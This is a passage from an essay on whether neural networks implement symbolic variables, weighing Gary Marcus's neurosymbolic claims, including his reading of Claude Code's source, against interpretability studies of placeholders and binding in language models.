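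Programs with very different mechanisms can get similar scores. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a purely symbolic program for the visual puzzles of the earlier ARC-AGI-2. It scored 13.33 per cent on the public puzzles, a score they describe as comparable with the top three on the private puzzles in 2025. The program has explicit variables, yet current language models do far better on such puzzles, so having variables is evidently not enough to solve them.

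### Marcus on tools and hybrids

Marcus has not argued for abandoning neural networks. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he described deep learning as one tool among many. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he proposed combining neural networks with symbolic methods, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI, in systems that also have explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world.

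Since 2025, Marcus has argued that the industry has adopted neurosymbolic AI without admitting it. His essay from that year, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, repeats his view that AI needs systems in which variables, and operations over them, can be stated explicitly, such as algorithms, equations and computer code. On this view, a language model that calls a code interpreter is a hybrid, because the interpreter does an important part of the work symbolically.

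Marcus's main example in 2026 was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code had leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he pointed to a central file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, much of it nested if-then rules. He took this as proof that Anthropic did not trust a language model alone to match patterns reliably. A month later, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code, and called the product's success "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001".

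Marcus is right that these products are not just neural networks, and that ordinary code does some jobs more reliably. But his 1998 claim was about what a network can learn, and the networks that Yang, Wu and Todd studied had no code interpreter. Claude Code contains if-then rules, but so does most other software. If any symbolic program around a network makes the system a hybrid, then every language model with a tokeniser is one. Critics have accused Marcus of retreating from his 1998 claim to the weaker claim about products, while his defenders reply that he has always wanted to combine networks with symbolic systems.

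The agent also writes code. When a language model produces a new function that works for any input, the network has composed an operation over variables, even if a conventional computer then runs it. Marcus's description attributes all the symbolic work to the computer.

Marcus's more substantial argument is about reliability. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) argues that larger models alone will not be enough and points to persistent problems with reliable symbolic reasoning. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* cites a study by Duggan, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz in which a hybrid used almost a hundred times less energy than a language-model approach. Marcus says the study also vindicates Apple's paper, but concedes that the hybrid was built for one purpose and that the neurosymbolic approach is only a starting point. In November, in *The great Generative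 AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) allowed that reliability might be improving, but doubted that it would improve fast enough to justify the money invested.

Other researchers consider hybrids a mistake. Scientific American quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, as calling neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the same reporters that adding a hand-made symbolic component is probably wrong. Both objections are to an engineering strategy and don't settle what a trained network does internally.

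### Have networks replaced symbols or learned them?

Griffiths and colleagues argue that the classic behavioural evidence for symbols in the mind no longer shows that a mind works by manipulating them. Psychologists used symbols to explain how people combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce endless new sentences and learn rules from a few examples, but neural networks now do much the same. Even in GPT-2's output, about 67 per cent of sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence shared.

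Griffiths and colleagues still give symbols a role by distinguishing the problem a system solves from the process it uses. Grammar, logic and code may be the best description of the problem, while a network solves it by a process that only approximates their rules. The researchers also note that language models learn from text and code that symbol users produced.

Yang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same successes. If a network can complete patterns with arbitrary tokens because it has developed placeholders, then that ability was good evidence of symbols after all. They think their results partly vindicate the old claim that human abilities require some form of symbol processing, whether innate or learned.

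The two views are closer than they sound. Taylor Webb is an author of both papers, and Thomas McCoy is an author of *Whither symbols* and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure*. Griffiths and colleagues explicitly allow that networks might turn out to implement symbolic systems. They wanted evidence about mechanisms, and some has since become available.

McCoy and colleagues take a position between eliminative and implementational connectionism. On their view, which they call limitivism after a proposal by Paul Smolensky, networks approach symbolic systems but never quite become them. They support this with results from a separate network, which they trained to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that the language model gpt-oss computes at the full stop. This network was 71 per cent accurate on gpt-oss's own vectors and 96 per cent accurate on vectors from the role-and-filler formula, though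 it had not been trained on these. The language model's vectors thus seem to contain a symbolic structure partly obscured by something else. It is not known whether the rest is noise or is useful to the model.

Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026) argue in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* that a structure counts as composed only if one can take it apart exactly, and that adding parameters cannot give a network an operation over variables. Their design binds and unbinds values exactly, using simple operations on bits. But exactness is a very demanding test for a theory of minds. Chuma and colleagues acknowledge that their operations would be only approximate in biological tissue, so a brain might fail this test too.

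### What would count against Marcus?

Marcus can answer any success by saying that the network implements variables, which makes his argument look impossible to refute. This is less of a problem than it was in 1998, because patching lets researchers test for placeholders without relying on the network's success. Li and Webb's networks with 100 tokens completed new prompts correctly but hardly responded when the researchers changed the supposed placeholder. If a network passed a test *outside* its training space with a similarly weak response, and a wide search found no other state that behaved like a variable, that would be strong evidence against Marcus's claim that extending universals requires variables. Li and Webb's result is weaker evidence, because the tokens had occurred in both roles during training and a low flip rate excludes only the mechanism it measures.

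Marcus's 1998 claim that the machinery must be innate is harder to defend. Chuma and colleagues recount his later, openly speculative proposal that genes build the necessary circuits. Suppose a network starts from random weights, learns to extend a rule, and turns out to contain placeholders. Marcus can say that the network implements variables, which protects his claim that variables are necessary. But that answer doesn't defend his claim about innateness if training produced the variables.

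Marcus's best reply is that the designers built in the essential part. Yang and colleagues concede that transformers have two useful features by design. They compare tokens directly, and they keep the information used to select a token separate from the information they retrieve. Li and Webb showed that neither feature is necessary, but their fully connected network still had a shared table and residual connections. The proofs show that without any sharing, the kind of network Marcus described, trained as he described, cannot reliably copy several unseen symbols, so experiments on that design are unlikely to refute him.

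When a network shares weights across tokens, the designer supplies part of a rule and training supplies the rest. A universally quantified rule consists of an operation, such as "copy", and the condition that it applies to every item. Shared weights supply much of that condition, because whatever the network learns to do with one token's numbers it can also do with another's. But the network still has to learn the operation. Wu's transformer had shared weights from the start, yet for its first 800 training steps it could not reliably follow a single assignment. Something must therefore be built in, but it can be much less than the registers, variables and operations that Marcus had in mind.

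This result concerns what a learner needs in principle, and children may still be born with more. McCoy and colleagues make the same reservation, because language models learn from far more data than children do. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person encounters roughly 10 million to 100 million words, compared with trillions of tokens for a large model. They add that networks trained on as much data as a child gets do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. If such a network learned to bind variables from ordinary speech, without code or written mathematics, it would be much harder to argue that children need to be born with the machinery to do so.
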